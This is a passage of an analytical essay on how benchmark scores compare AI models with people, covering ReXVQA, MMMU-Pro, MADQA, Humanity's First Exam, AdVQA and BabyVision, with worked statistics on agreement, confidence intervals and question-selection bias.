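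Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can exceed a human baseline on a visual benchmark without seeing any images. They trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a held-out test set, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with, and on average more than 10% higher than human radiologists. The model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, as a model can on VQA v2, and the radiologists had no such training. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it can read X-rays.

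The models in the MMMU-Pro table do appear to use images, however. On the 428 questions that none of them had answered correctly without an image, all three scored at least 67% once they had it. A model that ignored the image would mostly have repeated its wrong answers, and even fresh guesses would have scored only about 25%. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, the same procedure by contrast reduced the three models' scores from 61–69% to 15–23%, which is about the level of guessing with five options per question. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images or that all high scores are invalid.

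A high MMMU-Pro score is therefore good evidence that a model can answer college exam questions that come with images, and some evidence that it can extract information from those images. It can't show whether the model used the image on any particular question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone doesn't reveal this, so researchers have to compare the model's responses with and without the image. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a model may use the image on a question it could have answered without it.

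### Is background knowledge cheating?

One reply is that answering without the image is a legitimate part of the skill, because MMMU is supposed to test knowledge. A biology student who knows the stages of an infection doesn't need to study the figure either. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, found that models averaged 51.47% without the visual evidence, about 21 points lower than with it but about twice the 25.92% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute these correct answers to eliminating options, knowing the subject and occasional luck. They see this as what students do when an exam question lacks some information, and not as a sign that the models had memorised the questions.

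*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, explains in more detail why this works. Models can use the same clues a good engineer would. The text of some questions already states nearly all the conditions that determine the answer. In others, a model can reconstruct what the image must show from the options or a standard type of diagram.

This reply is convincing if the score is meant to show how well a model handles college questions. It also makes the comparison with the students fairer than the blind results might suggest, because the students could use their knowledge and textbooks too. But it doesn't make the score a valid measure of sight. Nobody has given the MMMU experts the questions without the images, as researchers did with the workers on the first version of VQA, so nobody knows how much of the human 82.6% or 88.6% depends on looking. The models' blind scores would be unremarkable if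 the students also scored 50% blind, but if the students scored 30%, models and people would be reaching similar totals in quite different ways.

Background knowledge also fails when an image shows something unexpected. One MMMU question asks which role the United States plays in a political cartoon, with "imperialist" and "savior" among the options. The cartoon portrays the country as a savior, but GPT-4V relied on what it associated with imperialism and answered incorrectly. A model that relies on background knowledge can be right most of the time and still fail on the questions where the image matters most.

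## MADQA: equal accuracy on different questions

Each MMMU question comes with its image, but on MADQA people and models first have to find the right page among 18,619 pages in 800 PDF files. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues introduced MADQA in March 2026 in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* The files come from DocumentCloud, a public archive, and include tax filings, toxicology reports, yearbooks and restaurant menus. They range in length from one page to 859.

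Professional annotators wrote 2,250 questions about these files, and 500 of them form the test set. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019. No single report covers the whole period, so the solver has to find two reports and add up the figures. Another asks which state scored highest for policies and programs in a 2015 ranking of bicycle-friendly states. The document shows the answer only through a dark shade of blue.

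### One search tool, two human scores

People searched with a keyword engine that ranks pages by BM25, a standard formula that favours pages containing the rarer words in a query. The models worked as agents with the same engine, choosing their own queries and deciding when to stop. After each query, an agent received images of the five best-matching pages, and it had to answer by the tenth round. The researchers logged each person's queries and page views, with the time of each.

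They also tested people in an oracle condition, which means that people received the pages containing the answer and only had to read them.

| | All 500 questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, handed the pages | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| People, searching | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, searching | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, searching | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 |
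| GPT-5, searching | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro matches people who searched and scores 17.2 points below people who were given the pages. Its answers are the same in both comparisons, so whether it ties with people or falls far below them depends only on which human condition is used.

The tie is the relevant result for an office that wants an agent to take over its staff's searches. The oracle score shows that people can find the answer to nearly every question on the page, so the questions are sound. But the 17.2-point gap can't show how much better people read than the model, because the people were given the pages and the model wasn't. In the misleading VisualMRC comparison, the model had the extra help instead.

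A fair comparison of reading would also give the models the right pages, but the MADQA results include no such test. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, does test GPT-5.4 with the right pages, and also with only the question.

Estimating Gemini's oracle score by removing the errors it made while searching would be unreliable, as the human results show. Borchmann and colleagues sorted wrong answers by the pages that each person or model cited. People cited the wrong document on 2.2% of the questions and the wrong page of the right document on 4.6%. On another 9.4%, or about 47 questions, they cited at least one right page and still answered incorrectly. But in the oracle condition, they missed only about three questions in total.

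Receiving the pages therefore did more than save people the search. Many of their errors look like lapses of attention. One person was asked which trousers a dress code forbids and listed the permitted ones. Another was asked for the largest penalty in a court case and gave the second-largest. People who don't have to search may read more carefully. In other cases, the person had found only part of the evidence, such as a sodium reading without the page that gives the normal range. Models may benefit from the oracle condition in the same ways, but nobody can infer the size of that benefit from their search errors.

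### Cohen's kappa

Two equal scores can come from the same correct answers or from different ones. People missed 86 of the 500 questions. People and Gemini 3 Pro differed on 107, of which people alone solved 54 and Gemini alone solved 53. The other counts follow from these:

| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 360 | 54 |
| **People wrong** | 53 | 33 |

(Both totals are slightly above 82.2% because these counts treat a correct but wordy answer as right, while the official score gives it half credit.)

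People and Gemini agreed on 393 questions, or 79%, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. That sounds like a lot. But two participants who are each right about 83% of the time will often be right together by coincidence. If their successes were unrelated, the expected number of disagreements would be:

500 × (0.828 × 0.174 + 0.172 × 0.826) = 143

The official score of 82.2% gives almost the same figure, 146. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual disagreements fall below the number expected by chance:

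κ = 1 − actual disagreements / expected disagreements = 1 − 107/143 = 0.25

Kappa is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Borchmann and colleagues report 0.24, a trivial difference that may come from how they counted partly correct answers. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.37, so there is some shared difficulty, but not much.

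Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43, which at Gemini's accuracy corresponds to about 82 disagreements instead of 107. Kappa between people and the various agents ranged from 0.06 to 0.24, and the lowest values partly reflect gaps in accuracy. A participant who is right 83% of the time and a model that is right 19.5% of the time, like GPT-4.1 Nano, must disagree on most questions, so their kappa can't exceed about 0.10.

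Gemini solved 360 of the 414 questions that people solved, or 87%, so the paper's abstract is too strong in stating that people and the best agents "succeed on largely different questions". Their failures did largely differ, since both missed only 33 of the 140 questions that at least one of them missed.

Even for the failures, the evidence for "different competencies" is incomplete, because the agreement figures treat people as a single participant and don't show how often two people would agree. The researchers split the test into 20 batches of 25 questions, and different people may have answered different batches. If many human errors are lapses of attention, a second person would probably miss different questions, and two people might also have a kappa as low as 0.24. Of the 86 questions that people missed, 24 were each solved by at least 70% of the models. Those 24 were probably not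 hard in themselves, which supports the explanation that people missed them through inattention.

Some of Gemini's 53 solo successes may also have come from memory. Six other models correctly answered 9.1% to 15.2% of the test questions without seeing any document. About three percentage points of that came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, but GPT-5 also gave the correct opening year of a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original, and people presumably know few facts like that.

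### Replacing people or working with them

An office that replaced its searchers with Gemini 3 Pro would get about as many wrong answers as before, but on different questions. For every 500 questions like these, 54 answers that used to be right would now be wrong, and 53 would improve. That may matter if the office has procedures for catching the mistakes its staff usually make. Of the questions that only Gemini got wrong, 43% were due to citing the wrong document and another 43% to misreading or incomplete evidence. Misreading or incomplete evidence accounted for 64% of the questions that only people got wrong. A supervisor used to checking whether staff copied a figure correctly from a report might not think to check whether Gemini had used the right report.

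People and the model often failed on different questions, so they could score higher by working together. At least one of them solved 467 of the 500 questions, or 93.4%. But a team would reach that score only if it knew which answer to trust on all 107 questions where only one was right. Choosing at random would give a total of about 413, no better than either alone.

Suppose the office has both the person and the model answer every question and accepts any answers that match. In the worst case, they give the same wrong answer on all 33 questions that both missed, and 360 of the 393 accepted answers, or 92%, are still right. When the answers differ, a second person could look at both answers and the pages cited for them. This is close to the oracle condition, in which people made hardly any mistakes, so the reviewer could probably settle most of these cases correctly.

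Adding a second model would give part of the same benefit as adding a person. If two models were each as accurate as Gemini and agreed with a kappa of 0.43, at least one would be right on about 91% of the questions, which is the upper limit on their combined accuracy. Replacing the second model with a person raises that limit by only two or three points, which might not justify the cost on easy archive searches.

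Between them, people and Gemini solved 467 questions (93.4%) with the same search tool, so many of the questions that each one missed could be answered with it. This also casts doubt on Borchmann and colleagues' view that the search tool explains the plateau near 80%.

### Pages, searches and minutes

On questions that need several pages of one document, people scored 79.6% and Gemini 66.8%. Both used the same search engine, but people could also open a document at a search result and turn its pages. Gemini saw only the pages that matched its queries and needed another query to see the next page, which is a disadvantage when a table runs across pages. Some of the 12.8-point gap may therefore reflect the interface rather than the ability to plan a search. Consistent with this, people had no such lead on questions about several documents, where turning pages helps less.

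The paper describes people as far more efficient than Gemini. After one query, people had answered about 50% of the questions correctly and Gemini 12%. But the rates at which their first queries found the right document were much closer, at about 80% for people and 70% for Gemini. Gemini could very likely have answered more than 12% of the questions at that point. The figure is probably low because Gemini seldom stopped after one search, whereas people often did, perhaps after reading several more pages of the document without using another query.

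Snowflake, the company behind the benchmark, writes in *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026) that agents had to work "roughly 5x as hard" as people. This figure compares the one or two rounds people typically needed with the "up to 9" agents needed. Because 9 is a maximum, the difference between typical values must be smaller.

The model also looks worse when effort is measured in searches than when it is measured in money. People took an average of 3.3 minutes per question (the median was two minutes), or 27.5 hours for the test set. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, a person would cost $1.10 a question. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the test as a search agent for $45, or nine cents a question. But when the same model could write its own code to work through the whole collection, it cost about $850 and its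 accuracy fell from 80.6% to 70.5%.

Borchmann and colleagues also measure whether extra searching pays off. They sort the questions by the number of steps a participant took, then keep a running total of how far the results are above or below that participant's average accuracy:

D<sub>k</sub> = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (y<sub>k</sub> − ȳ)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the average accuracy. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest. If a participant does well on questions with few steps and badly on those with many, the total rises and then falls, so the statistic is large. It was 14.6 for people, 25.8 for Gemini and 73.2 for GPT-5 Mini.

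The human score is close to what chance would produce. If accuracy had nothing to do with the number of steps, a participant with 82.2% accuracy on 500 questions would still score about 11 on average, and above 15 one time in twenty. So people's accuracy depended little on how often they searched. It was 86.4% after a single query and 79.5% after more than one. Snowflake takes the low score to mean that people spend effort rationally, but the score can't establish that. GPT-4.1 Nano got four fifths of the questions wrong and still scored 28.6, almost as good as Gemini.

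Human accuracy was more strongly related to the time taken. People were right on 86% of the questions they answered in under a minute, but on only 68% of those that took more than ten minutes. Harder questions presumably took longer, so the difference doesn't show that people would have done better by hurrying.

### How exact the tie is

The results table in the paper gives both scores of 82.2% as "± 2.0" and calls this a confidence interval, without stating the level. For 500 questions, the standard error is:

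√(0.822 × 0.178 / 500) = 1.7 points

A 95% interval would be about ±3.4, nearly twice the stated ±2.0. The stated margin is much closer to one standard error, and an interval of that width would contain the true score only about three times in four. The researchers write that their intervals also allow for uncertainty about the language model that grades the answers, which should make them wider than ±3.4. The stated margins are better read as roughly standard errors, and doubling them gives an approximate 95% interval.

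A more informative check is a paired test of the 107 disagreements, such as McNemar's test or the exact sign test that *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026) uses to compare document search systems. The disagreements split 54 to 53, so there is no sign of a difference. But the 95% interval for the difference extends about four points either way, so the true gap on such questions could be three points in favour of either people or the model.

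The lead on questions about several pages of one document is less certain than the overall tie. The benchmark has 186 such questions in total. If all of them were in the test set, the margin of error on the 12.8-point gap would be about 9 points. If the test set had only its proportional share, about 41, the margin would be 19 points and chance could explain the gap.

### How the models' results shaped the test

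The researchers chose the 500 test questions partly by how 16 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, had done on the full benchmark. They reserved 100 of the 500 for questions that almost none of the models had solved. They filled the rest with questions that the best models tended to get right and weaker models tended to get wrong.

These two rules bias the comparison in opposite directions. The first lowers every model's score relative to people's, because nobody picked questions that people had failed. The second favours Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first among the 16. The net effect is unclear, so a random sample of the 2,250 questions might not have produced a tie.

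The second rule also affects kappa. Models of similar strength tend to succeed or fail together on questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Choosing these questions raises the agreement between such models without raising their agreement with people, so part of the difference between 0.43 and 0.24 may come from the selection.

The paper describes the reserved questions as ones that "no current model can solve". Gemini must have solved some of them, because it scored 82.2% and a model that missed them all could score at most 80%. In the final results, only 42 test questions were each solved by fewer than 10% of the models, although 100 places were reserved. One likely reason is that the researchers seem to have used ANLS\* for the selection. It gives zero to many correct answers, so models had probably answered some of the reserved questions correctly but in the wrong form.

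Finally, the researchers revised some reference answers after seeing results. They reviewed the questions that every model and every person had missed, replaced fewer than 1% of the reference answers and extended fewer than 5%, mostly by adding optional context. Reviewing questions that everyone missed doesn't obviously favour either side, but the researchers wouldn't have caught a wrong reference answer that some model or person happened to match. The revisions also make the 99.4% slightly weaker evidence that the questions are sound, since the researchers had already repaired some questions that people missed.

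### After March 2026

Borchmann's ICML 2026 slides repeat the March results, with Gemini 3 Pro still the top model, and link to a public leaderboard for new entries. The tie therefore applies to models from around the start of 2026, and a current model may well score above the human baseline.

*DocPilot* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses MADQA to compare several search methods built on GPT-5.4. The paper's own agent can scan thumbnails of all the pages and zoom in on details, so it doesn't depend on keyword searches. A score from such a system would no longer be comparable with the 82.2% accuracy of people who had only the keyword engine. People might also do better if they could look through thumbnails.

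Training is another difference between the people and some models. The 1,750 questions outside the test set are public, with their answers, and Liang and colleagues used recorded searches on MADQA questions to train a small model. Training of this kind gives a model practice with the benchmark's documents and the annotators' style of question. Researchers could find out how much that practice helps by giving a few people the same public questions before they take the test.

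## Humanity's First Exam: questions chosen to be easy for people

MADQA's developers reserved a fifth of their test for questions that almost none of 16 models had solved. In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which every question is derived from one that some model had got wrong. They wanted questions that need no expertise and that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

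The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the questions (58%) include an image and the other 228 are text only, so the overall score is only partly a VQA score.

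The researchers took their first ideas from posts on X and Reddit that showed models' silly mistakes. They then wrote new seeds and tested each one four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in May and June 2026. A seed qualified only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or perception, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd, a criterion the researchers call "Shock Value". In all, 321 seeds met these requirements, and fewer than half were used in the final exam.

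### Three raters out of four

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four independent raters answered each final seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Faisal doesn't say who the raters were, so it is unclear whether they came from the kind of representative sample that Burnell, one of the exam's authors, had recommended.

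*BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions without images, was also meant to be trivially easy for people, but it has no formal human baseline.

The raters averaged 90.8%, missing about one question in eleven, which is more than the word "easy" suggests. If that average covers the 136 final seeds, as Faisal's wording implies, all four raters were right on about 86 of them, and the other 50 or so each had one wrong answer. The questions are still easy for people as a group, since a majority vote of the raters would score 100%, because seeds with two or more wrong answers were excluded.

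The 90.8% is probably also a little too high. Suppose people get a type of seed right 70% of the time. By luck, about 65% of such seeds would get at least three right answers out of four, and the raters would average 84% on those seeds. A new group of people answering the same questions would average 70%. The effect is smaller for seeds that nearly everyone gets right, but the raters' answers shouldn't be used both to select the questions and to measure how well people do on them.

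### Sixteen right answers in a row

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. By that measure, they did better than the raters, although the models answered both the seeds and the variants.

The researchers' main measure is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. Here is an invented family about missing parts, with a model's answers:

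| Question | Right answer | Model's four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs without steam (seed) | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Candles without a flame | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Bottles without a cap | 6 | 6, 6, 5, 6 |
| Cars without headlights on | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The model gave 15 right answers out of 16, or 94%, but it scores zero for the family under the strict rule because it once counted five bottles instead of six. It would get full credit under a looser rule that requires only one right answer to each question in four tries. The top five models scored 100% under the looser rule and averaged 85.8% under the strict one.

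GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% by the strict rule. Under that rule, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. None of the models could search the web or run code.

If a model is right with probability p on every question and its mistakes are unrelated, its expected score by the strict rule is:

p¹⁶

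For p = 0.978, this is 70%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 22 points more than that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Its strict score is equivalent to failing about ten of the 136 families. If all its mistakes were in ten families, it would have answered wrongly nearly 30% of the time in those. Concentrated mistakes are easier to work around than a small risk of error on every question, if users know which kinds of question to avoid.

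Nobody seems to have scored people by the strict rule. The 90.8% comes from single attempts at the seeds, with no repeats or variants. Getting all 16 answers right requires getting the seed right the first time, so the raters could have averaged at most 90.8% by the strict rule, slightly less than GPT-6.2 Astra. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have averaged only 21%, but the true figure is probably well above that because someone who understands one question in a family is likely to understand the others. GPT-6.2 Astra's score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so these figures don't establish that the model is ahead, but they also provide no evidence that an individual person is more consistent than the best model.

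Giving people the same question four times would be an odd test because they would remember their first answer, whereas a model starts afresh on each attempt. It would be fairer to have people and models answer each of the four questions in a family once, and give credit only if all four answers are right.

### How selection produces a human lead

When researchers keep questions that people pass and models fail, they can create a large human lead out of nothing. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated (the numbers are invented):

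| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 810 | 90 |
| **Person wrong** | 90 | 10 |

A benchmark made of the 90 questions in the top right corner would give the person 100% and the model 0%, although they are equally good. The 90 questions in the opposite corner would make an equally convincing benchmark with the scores reversed. Only a new test can show whether the mistakes were bad luck or the model failed for a lasting reason, such as being unable to read small text. If they were bad luck, both would score about 90% when they tried the selected questions again. If the model had a lasting problem, it would fail them again.

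Human-Adversarial VQA, or AdVQA, is an older benchmark with much harsher selection. Online workers saw a photograph and typed questions about it until the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge gave an answer they considered wrong. Two other workers then checked that the answer really was wrong and that the question both needed the photograph and could be answered from it, with a third to break ties. Sheng and colleagues then collected ten reference answers for each question and scored people and models with VQA accuracy:

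| | VQA v2 | AdVQA test set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 |
| The model that workers tried to fool | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| The same design, trained again | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66 | 33.52 |

(People scored 87.53% on AdVQA's validation set. The 89.01% reported for them elsewhere lies between the two figures.)

The human lead over the fooled model grew from 7 points on VQA v2 to 81 points on AdVQA. About 10 points of the increase came from a higher human score, probably because the workers had rejected unclear questions, leaving more specific ones. About 63 points came from the model's lower score. The model was wrong on practically every question by design, and it scored 10.33% instead of zero because VQA accuracy gives partial credit. On a sample of questions where all ten annotators agreed, it scored 0.1%.

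When the researchers retrained the same design from a different random starting point, it scored 16 points higher on AdVQA, though slightly lower on VQA v2. The workers had evidently found some weaknesses specific to the copy they had fooled. Part of the gain may have another cause, because the researchers used AdVQA's validation set to choose the version of every model except the fooled one.

Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, however. The retrained model was still more than 64 points behind people. Models of other designs mostly scored between 25% and 29%, about the same as always giving the most common answer for each type of question (27.39%). M4C did best, probably because many of the questions were about text in the photograph. Further training on AdVQA's validation questions improved two of the models by only about five points. So the workers had also found weaknesses that models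 of the time shared, months before one of them overtook the human baseline on VQA v2.

The model's failure rate is better measured across all the questions that workers wrote, before any selection. They wrote 75,669 questions, and other workers confirmed that the model failed on 28,522 of them, or 38%. The workers accepted the model's answers to more than half of the questions they had written to defeat it. Even 38% greatly overstates the failure rate on ordinary questions, because people who use such a system are normally looking for an answer rather than trying to make it fail.

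Humanity's First Exam selected its questions much less strictly. The five models gave 20 answers in total to each seed, and one wrong answer was enough for the seed to qualify. If each answer had a 95% chance of being right and mistakes were unrelated, 64% of seeds would still qualify. The older models may therefore have usually answered many of the questions correctly too. This helps explain how newer models could score 98% on a benchmark built from model failures, and outscore the human raters on a single try.

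### BabyVision: children, adults and basic visual skills

*BabyVision* also has questions meant to be easy for people, but its developers didn't select them by testing models, which makes the human lead more informative. They used textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development to define 22 types of task, such as following a line through a tangle, finding a shadow or counting stacked blocks. They then looked for similar pictures online and wrote 388 questions, keeping only those on which two experts agreed about the answer. The choice of tasks still favours people to some extent, because the developers left out pictures that required cultural knowledge or contained much text, which models are often good at.

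The 16 adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, even though all the models ran at their highest reasoning effort. Here are some of the results by type of task:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Finding two identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
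| Finding the rule in a pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| **All 388 questions** | **94.1** | **49.7** | **34.4** |

The perfect human score on blocks is surprising. The model scores imply that there are 22 such questions, so if 100% is a plain average, 16 adults gave 352 answers without an error. In StateSight, thirty adults scored 68.8% on a similar task. BabyVision's blocks may be easier to count, or its developers may have combined the adults' answers differently. Neither explanation would remove the gap of almost 80 points between people and models, but the contrast with StateSight shows how much "easy for people" depends on the pictures.

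The developers also tested children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each age group, all from one school population. The children had a 45-minute class period to answer 20 of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that consistently scored higher than the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, 20 points is four questions, and as in StateSight, an unlucky choice of questions would have affected everyone. The paper's abstract also misleads by comparing Gemini's 49.7% with the six-year-olds' score, because Gemini's score comes from all 388 questions. It overstates the result, too, by saying that even three-year-olds "can solve effortlessly" the tasks, when at least one model scored higher than they did.

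Having to answer in words may have put models at a disadvantage on questions that a person would solve by tracing a line with a finger. To test this, the developers had image-generating models draw their answers to 280 of the questions. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, answered 18.3% correctly and failed every maze. The option to draw didn't reveal a hidden ability, but since these were different models, the result doesn't show that drawing is a worse way for models to answer.

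All these scores are for models from around the end of 2025. The leading models of November 2026 do far better on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, but BabyVision has different questions, so those results don't show how the newer models would score on it.

### Rare failures and where they occur

An average can hide failures that matter to users. If a job has 23 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that is right 97% of the time will fail more than half the time, assuming that mistakes are unrelated and nobody catches them. The failure rate would be lower for jobs that avoid the model's weak spots and higher for jobs that rely on them. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and that developers also need to know how often it fails at simple things. The results by family support this argument, because models with nearly the same score on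 a single try can differ by more than ten points when they have to be right every time.

Developers can also use such tests to find models' weaknesses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text. We would expect most errors to be visual, since 58% of the questions have images. But each question with images still produced about twice as many wrong answers as a text question, or somewhat more if some of the non-visual mistakes also came from questions with images.

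The exam supports the claim that the best models of late 2026 still make occasional mistakes on visual questions that most people get right. That is a useful warning for anyone who wants a model to count stock from photographs without supervision. The exam can't show how often a model will fail on a customer's ordinary photographs, because its questions aren't a random sample of what people ask. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to score models on a sample of real requests without first removing the ones that models get right.

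The choice of seeds may also bias comparisons between companies. Google and Anthropic each had two models among the five used to choose the seeds, while OpenAI had one. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam may contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. AdVQA suggests that some weaknesses disappear when developers retrain a model, so this may not account for much of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead.

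Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and is running a competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Winning entries may help shape future versions of the exam. If they do, model scores could fall from one version to the next even if no model got worse, because the new questions would be based on what newer models got wrong.
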